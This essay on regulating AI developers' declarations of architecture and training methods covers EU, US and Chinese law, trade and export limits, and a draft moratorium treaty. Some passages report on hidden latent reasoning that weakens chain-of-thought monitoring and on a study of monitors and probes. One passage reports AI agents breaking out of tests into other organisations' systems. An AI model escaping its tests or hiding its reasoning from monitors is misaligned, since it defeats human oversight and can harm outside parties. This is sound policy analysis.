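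Suppose the invented model Larch, with 40 billion active parameters, has 60 layers and an attention dimension of 16,000. The first term comes to 240 billion operations per token. If the developer trains with sequences of 4,000 tokens, attention adds about 12 billion, or 5%. At Larch's full context length of 500,000 tokens, attention would add 1,440 billion, six times the first term. Larch's sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens, so the actual figure would be lower, but an official could work it out only from the details of the attention design.

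Developers rarely do much training at the full context length, so the correction is usually small. Erben and colleagues calculate that it raises the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B by about 6%, from 3.8 to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then extended the context in two phases, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. The batch sizes in its technical report imply that these phases covered roughly 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. They used about five times as many chip-hours per token as pretraining, but only 4% of the project's total chip-hours.

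A regulator can learn almost nothing about training compute from a declared context length of 128,000 tokens. The declaration can also go out of date quickly, because a developer could declare a short context, complete the regulator's process, and lengthen the context a few weeks later. Extending DeepSeek-V3's context 32-fold cost $238,000 at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed.

Context length is more informative about the memory a model needs for earlier text. V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 128,000 tokens would take about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama. To estimate how many copies of a model a data centre could run, an official would need to know the model's attention design as well as its context length. The memory also grows with the number of conversations the system handles at once. *FengHuang*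 (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, predicts that agents will increase the demand for long contexts.

A regulator might care about long contexts mainly because of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent repairing a large program has to keep track of the files it has read, the changes it has tried and the errors that followed. If all of this fits in the context, the agent can refer back to any part of it. A declared context length of one million tokens therefore gives a regulator good reason to ask for tests on tasks of that length.

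Context length would tell a regulator how much text a model can take in, but not how well the model uses it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list difficulties with attention over long contexts among the obstacles to extended reasoning. DeepSeek's evidence that V3 works well up to 128,000 tokens comes from "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model must find a fact that testers planted in a long text. Finding one fact is much easier than combining hundreds into a plan. A short context does not rule out long tasks, since an agent can save notes to a file and read them later.

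### Reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

Training techniques matter to a regulator partly because some have large effects but add little to total compute. All of V3's training after pretraining and context extension took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the project's total. This training included reinforcement learning and distillation from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and DeepSeek reports that the distillation notably improved V3's reasoning.

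Erben and colleagues give a similar example. Tülu 405B is Llama 3.1 405B with further training, including a technique that teaches the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. This technique took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques of this kind, which take little compute, can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

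A regulator would learn little from a declaration that a developer used reinforcement learning, because nearly every leading developer does. It would learn more from the kinds of task the developer rewarded. If a developer rewarded a model for finding flaws in software, the regulator should test the model's hacking abilities, even if the developer sells it as a coding assistant. The developer could obscure this by describing the tasks, accurately, as "software engineering".

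If a model was distilled, the most useful fact to declare is which model was its teacher. The Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's FLOP figure, so an official can't learn anything about the teacher from that figure. An official who knows which model was the teacher can look up its test results and check the student for the same abilities.

Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute used to generate data they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. An official cannot tell whether a developer has followed these rules without knowing which data was synthetic and where it came from.

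The same applies to models that developers assemble from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10²⁵, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the weights that go into the combined model, giving 10²⁶. The regulator can apply either rule only if the declaration lists the models that were combined.

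These facts about origins are among the easiest to leave out. According to Erben and colleagues, it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model produced it. A developer that trained on a competitor's outputs without permission would also have a strong reason not to mention it. Asking is still worthwhile, because a false answer in a formal declaration gives a whistleblower or an inspector a specific claim to contradict.

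### Readable and hidden reasoning

Whether a model reasons in readable text affects how well people can supervise it, whatever its level of capability. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, and read them back as they continue. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes an accidental safety benefit of this design, which is that people, or weaker models they trust more, can check the steps for signs of trouble. The text does not always faithfully show how the model reached its answer, but it is often useful.

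Some newer designs do this work in hidden internal states, which people sometimes call "neuralese" or latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one common form:

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal state after step t, a long list of numbers. An ordinary model uses it to choose the next word, whereas a latent reasoning model feeds it back in as the next input, eₜ₊₁, either unchanged or after a learned adjustment, g. After a set number of these steps, the model starts writing its answer. Another form, the looped transformer, passes the data through the same layers repeatedly. Neither form produces written steps for a supervisor to read.

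This became a public issue in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth". Other outlets covered the story within days, including Semafor in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026). Many people first learned from the press about a design choice with consequences for safety. A duty to declare new designs would give a regulator a more dependable way to find out.

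How much an official should infer from "hidden reasoning" is less clear. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared small models that reasoned in text with others that reasoned in hidden states. They gave the models mathematics and common-sense questions, with and without a one-sentence hint suggesting the correct answer. If the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the model as relying on it. They then tested whether various monitors could detect this reliance without seeing the model's answer to the question without the hint.

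The most consistently successful monitor was a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activity as it produced the answer. It worked for both kinds of reasoning. Monitors that read written reasoning did about as well on mathematics, where a model that had copied the hint often showed working that did not lead to its answer. They had less of an advantage on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Overall, detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was readable.

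These models had only about one billion parameters and reasoned briefly, and the researchers had trained them further to rely on hints. A frontier model that reasons for hours may be much harder to monitor with a probe. Still, the study suggests that an official who learns that a model reasons in hidden states should ask whether evaluators can have access to its internals. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Evaluators might need access to a model's internals for all three.

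If regulators asked only whether a model produces a chain of thought, a developer could easily give a true but misleading answer. The model could write a readable summary of its reasoning while doing most of the difficult work in hidden states. It would be better to ask how much computation the model can do between one readable token and the next.

### Predicting capability from a design

No accepted formula predicts what a model can do from a description of its design. DeepSeek's experiments with load balancing in V3 illustrate this. The usual way to keep a router from overusing a few experts is to penalize imbalance during training, but a strong penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small positive or negative adjustment to each expert's score in the router and updated it after every training step.

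To test this, DeepSeek trained pairs of models with the same size and data but different balancing methods. The new method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 22.0 to 22.6 at 16 billion total parameters and from 40.2 to 46.3 at 229 billion. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it raised the score by 0.8 points in the smaller pair and lowered it by 1.1 in the larger. An official could have read a complete description of the method and still not have predicted these results.

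DeepSeek also relied on testing rather than prediction. Zhao and colleagues explain that the company tests each new technique extensively on small models, does limited tuning at large scale, and only then includes it in a full training run. Specialists can often make a reasonable guess about the effect of a familiar technique, but for a new one, the developer's trial results would be much more informative than a description of how it works.

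This seriously limits what declarations can do, especially for deciding whether to allow a training run. A regulator that based this decision on a list of techniques would often be guessing.

Declarations can still help a regulator decide where to look. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave very small amounts of compute out of their totals, but would allow authorities to demand details of a technique that uses little compute if it seems to raise dangerous capabilities. They expect this to give authorities technical information about new methods they would otherwise miss. Declarations also make comparisons more useful. DeepSeek's larger pair of models would have had identical entries for total parameters, active parameters and training tokens, yet their programming scores differed by six points. An official who noticed such a gap between two declared models could check which techniques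 differed, although if the models came from different companies, the training data would be another likely cause.

The same records would help regulators revise compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues note that measuring algorithmic efficiency at frontier scale through experiments is prohibitively expensive, so regulators have little direct evidence of how fast compute requirements are falling. They also describe how thresholds could stop working altogether if developers kept reusing the same pretrained models and improving them with later training that uses little compute. A regulator would see this happening if declarations had to name the starting model. It could also see whether an efficiency gain came from a published technique that many developers had adopted or from one company's secret. A published technique would be a reason to lower the threshold for everyone, while a secret one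 might justify only closer attention to that company.

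## Which laws require or limit such declarations?

The EU has the most detailed duty to document architecture and training methods, but a developer usually keeps the file until the AI Office asks for it. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, without asking how those developers build their models. China makes companies register algorithms, mainly to supervise what they show the public. Other laws limit disclosure. Trade agreements restrict when governments can demand source code, and export controls restrict what technical knowledge a developer can send abroad.

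### The AI Act's documentation duty

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop such a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is a thousandth of California's, so the duty also covers models well below the frontier.

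Each provider has to write two sets of documentation and keep them up to date. The first follows Annex XI and goes to the AI Office on request. National authorities that need it request it through the AI Office. The second follows Annex XII, and the provider must give it to downstream firms, which build products on the model, without waiting for the AI Office to get involved.

| Fact about the model | Annex XI, for the AI Office | Annex XII, for downstream firms |
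|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Context length | Not mentioned, only the format of inputs and outputs | Yes, as the maximum size of inputs and outputs |
| Training methods and techniques | Yes | No |
| Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | Yes | No |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
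| Energy consumption | Yes, known or estimated | No |
| Training data | Type, origin, selection, number of data points and how the developer obtained them | Type, origin and selection |

Downstream firms get the information they need to run the model, but only the regulator gets the information that would help someone build a competing model. Context length is an exception, since Annex XI does not name it.

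The AI Act requires these items "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves much room for judgement. Larch's developer could give a rationale for using 256 experts without revealing the algorithmic secret, by writing that it chose the number "for efficiency". It would reveal the secret if it described the trial runs that led to the choice.

The short entries suggested in the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form point towards the vaguer answer, although the form allows a few hundred words for the training process. Providers also use the form to report the total number of parameters but not the active number, so an official who wanted to calculate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model would have to request the active number separately. The Commission could add the active count to Annex XI without new legislation, because Article 53 lets it amend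 the annex as technology changes.

Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. These models include those above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and any below it that the Commission designates, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The number of parameters is one of the criteria it considers. For these models, Annex XI requires the documentation to also cover evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

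Two of the duties for these models apply without a request. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The notification is mainly about compute, though a provider can use it to argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. Developers who have signed the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security must also send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. This report is the closest thing in current EU practice to a routine declaration of methods. It includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and training method, and of how these differ from those of the developer's other models.

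### Open models and modified models

Developers of open models can avoid both sets of documentation if they meet three conditions. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model without payment, the weights and information about the architecture and use must be public, and the model must not have systemic risk. The reasoning is that a regulator can already study an open model. This is true of its architecture, but much less so of its training, because published weights do not show which techniques the developer used or why.

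Whether the full documentation duty applies to DeepSeek's V4-Pro may depend on which compute is counted. Its estimated pretraining compute, about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is slightly below the systemic-risk threshold. If that were the total and the licence qualified, V4-Pro, one of the strongest open models, would be exempt from the duty. Including reinforcement learning and the compute used to produce synthetic data might put it over the threshold, and the full duty would then apply.

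A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V4-Pro, this threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that added 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning would have no documentation duty under Article 53, even if the new training made the model much better at a dangerous task. Companies that exceed the threshold must document only their changes and the new training data. The Commission set the threshold high to spare small developers.

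### What Article 78 protects

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 covers anything the AI Office receives under Article 53. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved must protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. An authority that follows this deletion rule should not build up a permanent library of secret algorithmic methods.

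However, Article 78 allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have adequate confidentiality arrangements. Information that a developer declares in Brussels could therefore lawfully reach another government.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July, shows how the secrets could also reach outsiders during a legal case. If the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the law and has a competitor's documents in its file, the developer gets versions with the business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can see the full documents, unless the Commission decides in an exceptional case that the likely harm outweighs the right to a defence. These lawyers and experts may not tell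 their client what they read. For three years they must inform the Commission if they go to work for the client or one of its competitors, but they would still know about any training methods they had read about.

The same regulation lets the Commission or independent experts evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. It can demand the source code, the weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. This is well beyond what Annex XI requires, although the evaluators do not have to take a copy.

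The Commission checks the experts' security arrangements before appointing them and considers whether they have had ties to the developer in the past year. It can order the developer to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. That stops the developer from learning how the Commission tests models, but also removes a record that could help trace a leak.

### Enforcement in December 2026

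The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments have delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the powers over general-purpose models are already in force. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

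The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, reads them as a sign that the office now expects companies to have the necessary documentation ready.

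Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv does not list architecture or training techniques among the subjects of these questions.

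A later set of questions from the Commission came closer to covering model design. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that it also wants information about claims that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. A full answer would be hard to give without describing design choices such as hidden reasoning. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

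No request for the Annex XI documentation itself is publicly known. The office may well have made one in private, since its letters and dialogues are not public. Still, the early record suggests that officials have looked into methods when an incident or a specific worry gave them a reason.

These incidents also exposed a gap in when the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could therefore use a powerful new method internally for months without having to document it. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap somewhat, because they count a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential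 to a product it sells.

The office may also lack the resources to make good use of the documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Uuk's summary, Pour Demain and others have since argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Longer descriptions of training methods would add to this work, and the office would need specialist staff to check many of them.

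### The United States

No US law in force requires developers to declare their architecture. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, find no single federal law aimed at developers of highly capable AI, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The main rules come from two states.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for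 managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

The developer does not have to report the architecture, the parameter count, the training techniques or even the compute figure that brings it under the law. When it publishes documents, it can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

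Lawmakers probably did not expect SB 53's threshold to exclude most Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan disclosed that these models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they are not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic does not have to publish a report with each one. Its company-wide duties remain if it has trained any model above the threshold. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's decisions as it implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. How it handles the threshold is likely to be one of those decisions.

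New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. It also sets thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, allows trade-secret redactions, and does not require developers to disclose model architecture. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, a rare attempt to include a training technique in a legal threshold.

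The federal government came closer to requiring declarations in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their security for the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but it did not ask companies to explain their architecture. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

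The current administration has its own framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but the public does not know what, if anything, officials ask developers about their training methods. The framework resulted from a June 2026 executive order. The White House calls it voluntary and says it completed the framework on 1 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has not released the text. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

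A framework proposed in October 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would help the government judge how quickly a company might find new methods, without necessarily revealing the methods. For example, a developer could report that AI agents ran most of its experiments without saying which ones worked. For a regulator deciding how often to revise a compute threshold, this information might be almost as useful as a description of the latest technique.

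### China's algorithm filing

Since 2022, China has required providers to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see. The duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and later rules extended it to generative AI. It does not depend on training compute, so a small chatbot may have to be registered while a much larger model that the public cannot use does not.

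A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the company's name, the type of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Generative services that can shape public opinion also need a security assessment.

Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, inspectors can ask for more than the filing contains. If an authority requires it, a provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and the mechanisms of its algorithms. The provider must also give any necessary technical help, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The power to ask about "mechanisms" is broad enough to cover architecture and probably training techniques. But the filing is designed for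 supervising content, so much of it would be irrelevant to a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it asks about design and methods | Recipient | Timing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex XI | Architecture, parameters, techniques, reasons for design choices, compute | AI Office | On request | Article 78 |
| EU, Annex XII | Architecture, parameters, context length | Downstream firms | When they plan to build on the model | Provider can protect trade secrets |
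| EU, code's safety chapter | High-level account of architecture and training | AI Office | By release, for models with systemic risk | Article 78 |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing specific | Public and Office of Emergency Services | At release, with regular summaries to the state | Redactions, and a public-records exemption for state reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing specific | Public and a new state office | From January 2027 | Redactions |
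| US order of 2023, revoked | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | During development | Defense Production Act |
| US framework of 2026 | Undisclosed | Federal government | Before release | Framework itself unpublished |
| China, algorithm filing | Type of algorithm and self-assessment; mechanisms if inspectors ask | Cyberspace Administration | Within ten working days of launch | Officials protect trade secrets; part of the filing is public |

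Larch, with 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, would need a full Annex XI file in the EU. It is far too small to be covered by either state law, and would have been too small for the 2023 order. In China, the duty would depend on whether the public could use Larch. A developer selling Larch everywhere would therefore document its design choices mainly because of European law.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

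Trade agreements limit what governments can ask of foreign companies. Software firms wanted protection against countries that required them to hand over source code before selling there, so negotiators added clauses against such requirements.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, prohibits a government from requiring access to source code owned by a person from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The article's second paragraph lets regulators and courts require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

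Under this clause, a US regulator could probably demand a Canadian developer's training code while investigating an incident. A rule that every Canadian developer must file its code before selling a model would be much harder to defend, because it would not be tied to a specific investigation. The clause would not protect US developers from their own government.

The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar ban in Article 14.17, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It lacks the USMCA's exception for regulators, so a government that wanted source code would have to show that the software falls outside the ban or rely on one of the pact's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect health. The EU-UK trade agreement also protects source code, but lets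 regulators require it under laws on the public safety of users online.

The drafters of these clauses did not have to consider how they would apply to AI. A developer sells access to a model but keeps the training code inside the company. One could argue that the clauses do not protect the training code because it is not the software on sale. Others could argue that the clauses were meant to prevent exactly this kind of demand, where handing over code is a condition of market access.

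A regulator is less likely to breach trade law by asking for written descriptions than by asking for code. A parameter count is neither source code nor an algorithm. A detailed account of a training procedure might count as an algorithm under the USMCA, which defines the term as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. But the ban covers only algorithms expressed in the source code, and Annex XI asks for a description in words. Trade law is therefore an obstacle mainly to the most demanding level of declaration, which would require foreign developers to file their code routinely.

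Governments are also less united behind these clauses than they were. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

### Could export controls block a declaration?

Export controls could affect even a written description. These laws cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and sending a document to a foreign authority can count as an export. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have since answered the European Commission's questions, so US companies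 can clearly share some information with it, though their answers concerned incidents and safety practices more than training methods. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to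 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese developer sells access to a model in Europe over the internet, and the AI Office asks for its Annex XI documentation. Providing access would not need a licence under the draft, but explaining how the model works might, if the explanation included an unpublished method on the list. If the developer left the method out to avoid the risk of a penalty in China, it could be fined in Europe.

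How likely a declaration is to need a licence depends on its level of detail. Headline numbers would transfer hardly any technology. DeepSeek could declare the techniques described in its documentation because they are already public. Training code and the reasons for design choices are the most likely to need a licence, because their value lies in letting someone else reproduce the result.

Even then, a developer could argue that a compulsory filing is not an export. China's general rules on technology exports describe transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a document that a regulator demands does not clearly fall under any of these. The country's Export Control Law is broader and covers providing controlled items to foreign organisations. Outside export law, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial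 or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer could reasonably worry that the AI Office is such a body when it is preparing a fine.

A Chinese developer can therefore probably declare headline numbers and published techniques lawfully, but should expect to need permission to declare an unpublished method on the list. Permission might be easy to get, since the ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse, and a confidential declaration to a safety regulator serves a similar purpose. But the Chinese government would make the decision, so it would learn what the foreign regulator had asked and could refuse.

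The same problem would arise with an international verifying body, but the countries creating it would have a better solution. An agreement such as the draft moratorium treaty could require each member to permit declarations to the body under its own export laws. Without such a clause, a member could generally comply with the agreement but refuse an export licence for the method that inspectors most needed to see.

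## What would a moratorium agreement ask about an exempted run?

The most detailed answer is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. No government has adopted it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a verification body called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, at first made up of only these two countries, would oversee the technical body, and each country could veto its decisions.

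Under this draft, inspectors would see all of a developer's training code and data before training began. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

### Thresholds and carve-outs

The draft sorts new training runs by compute:

| Training compute | Status | What the technical body must receive or see |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Legal without approval | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with approval | All training code, all training data and a compute estimate |
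| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without a special exception | The same, on a literal reading |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility, so the lower threshold is roughly as much computation as someone could do on unmonitored chips in a reasonable time.

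Existing models have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training. Many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and are public, so nobody can recall them, but governments could still forbid large modifications. A company that added slightly more than 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's V4-Pro would break the agreement, though in the EU it would not have to document the change.

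The draft's exceptions, which it calls carve-outs, can cover safety evaluations, driving, medicine and anything else the technical body's Director-General considers safe. Projects of these kinds that fall between the two thresholds could get a presumption of approval. Larch, the invented general-purpose model, would probably not qualify.

The draft has no separate list of what an exempted run must declare. But its rules on inspectors and approved techniques apply to every run above 10²² FLOP, and the paragraph on carve-outs does not waive them. An exempted run would therefore probably have to meet the same requirements, plus any conditions the technical body adds.

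### Article IV step by step

Article IV of the draft sets out the procedure:

1. The developer's government reports the run to the technical body before it starts. The report includes all training code, all training data and an estimate of total compute. The body can ask for further documents.
2. The body's staff examine the code and data at the training facility or through a secure system the body has approved. Their access to the data is supervised and logged, with protections against copying. If they do not get enough access, the body can refuse the run.
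3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or require changes.
4. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer's side must report each change when it happens.
5. The body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, as well as the finished model. It can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

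These steps require far more code than the EU's Annex XI does, but less explanation. Larch's training code would show that the model has 256 experts per layer, but not necessarily that the developer had tried 64, or how much compute the finer division saved. The technical body would have to ask for the trial results separately.

Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices from the facility, but Article X weakens this protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If staff only read the code on site, the body may never hold a copy to pass on, but if their report contains the code, both governments would get it. Under another article, countries will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, which is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing. Negotiators would need to settle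 this before any developer could know who would see its algorithmic secrets.

### The list of approved techniques

The technical body would maintain the list, called the AI Technique Whitelist. The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, to include architectures, optimisers, training algorithms (such as those for reinforcement learning), and ways of splitting text into tokens, selecting and generating data, and dividing training among chips. Methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts, do not count.

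Inspectors cannot tell from a compute estimate whether a run complies with such a list, and a developer's summary could leave out the technique that matters. They therefore have to read the code and understand it well enough to recognise a new technique.

They would also need to know how specific each entry on the list is. If an entry reads only "mixture of experts", Larch's division into 256 experts complies, and its developer keeps a compute multiplier of 1.5 that the inspectors may not notice. If the entry specifies the number of experts, every developer would need permission for routine adjustments. The draft leaves the level of detail to the technical body. I expect this to be one of the hardest parts to write, because many efficiency gains come from details within a familiar technique.

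The list exists because the agreement also restricts research. Article VIII covers research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. It also covers research on more efficient AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it does not advance general abilities.

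Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. The first is algorithmic progress, which they estimate cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² after about 50 months. A developer could then match one of today's largest permitted runs in about a week on 16 chips, without reporting anything. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since some methods help small runs less than large ones.

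The second reason is that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. With a secret method that saved as much compute, a developer could stay at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and match Larch, which took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Officials could respond to steady progress by lowering the thresholds in time, but they might have no warning of a jump. The third reason is that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with much less compute.

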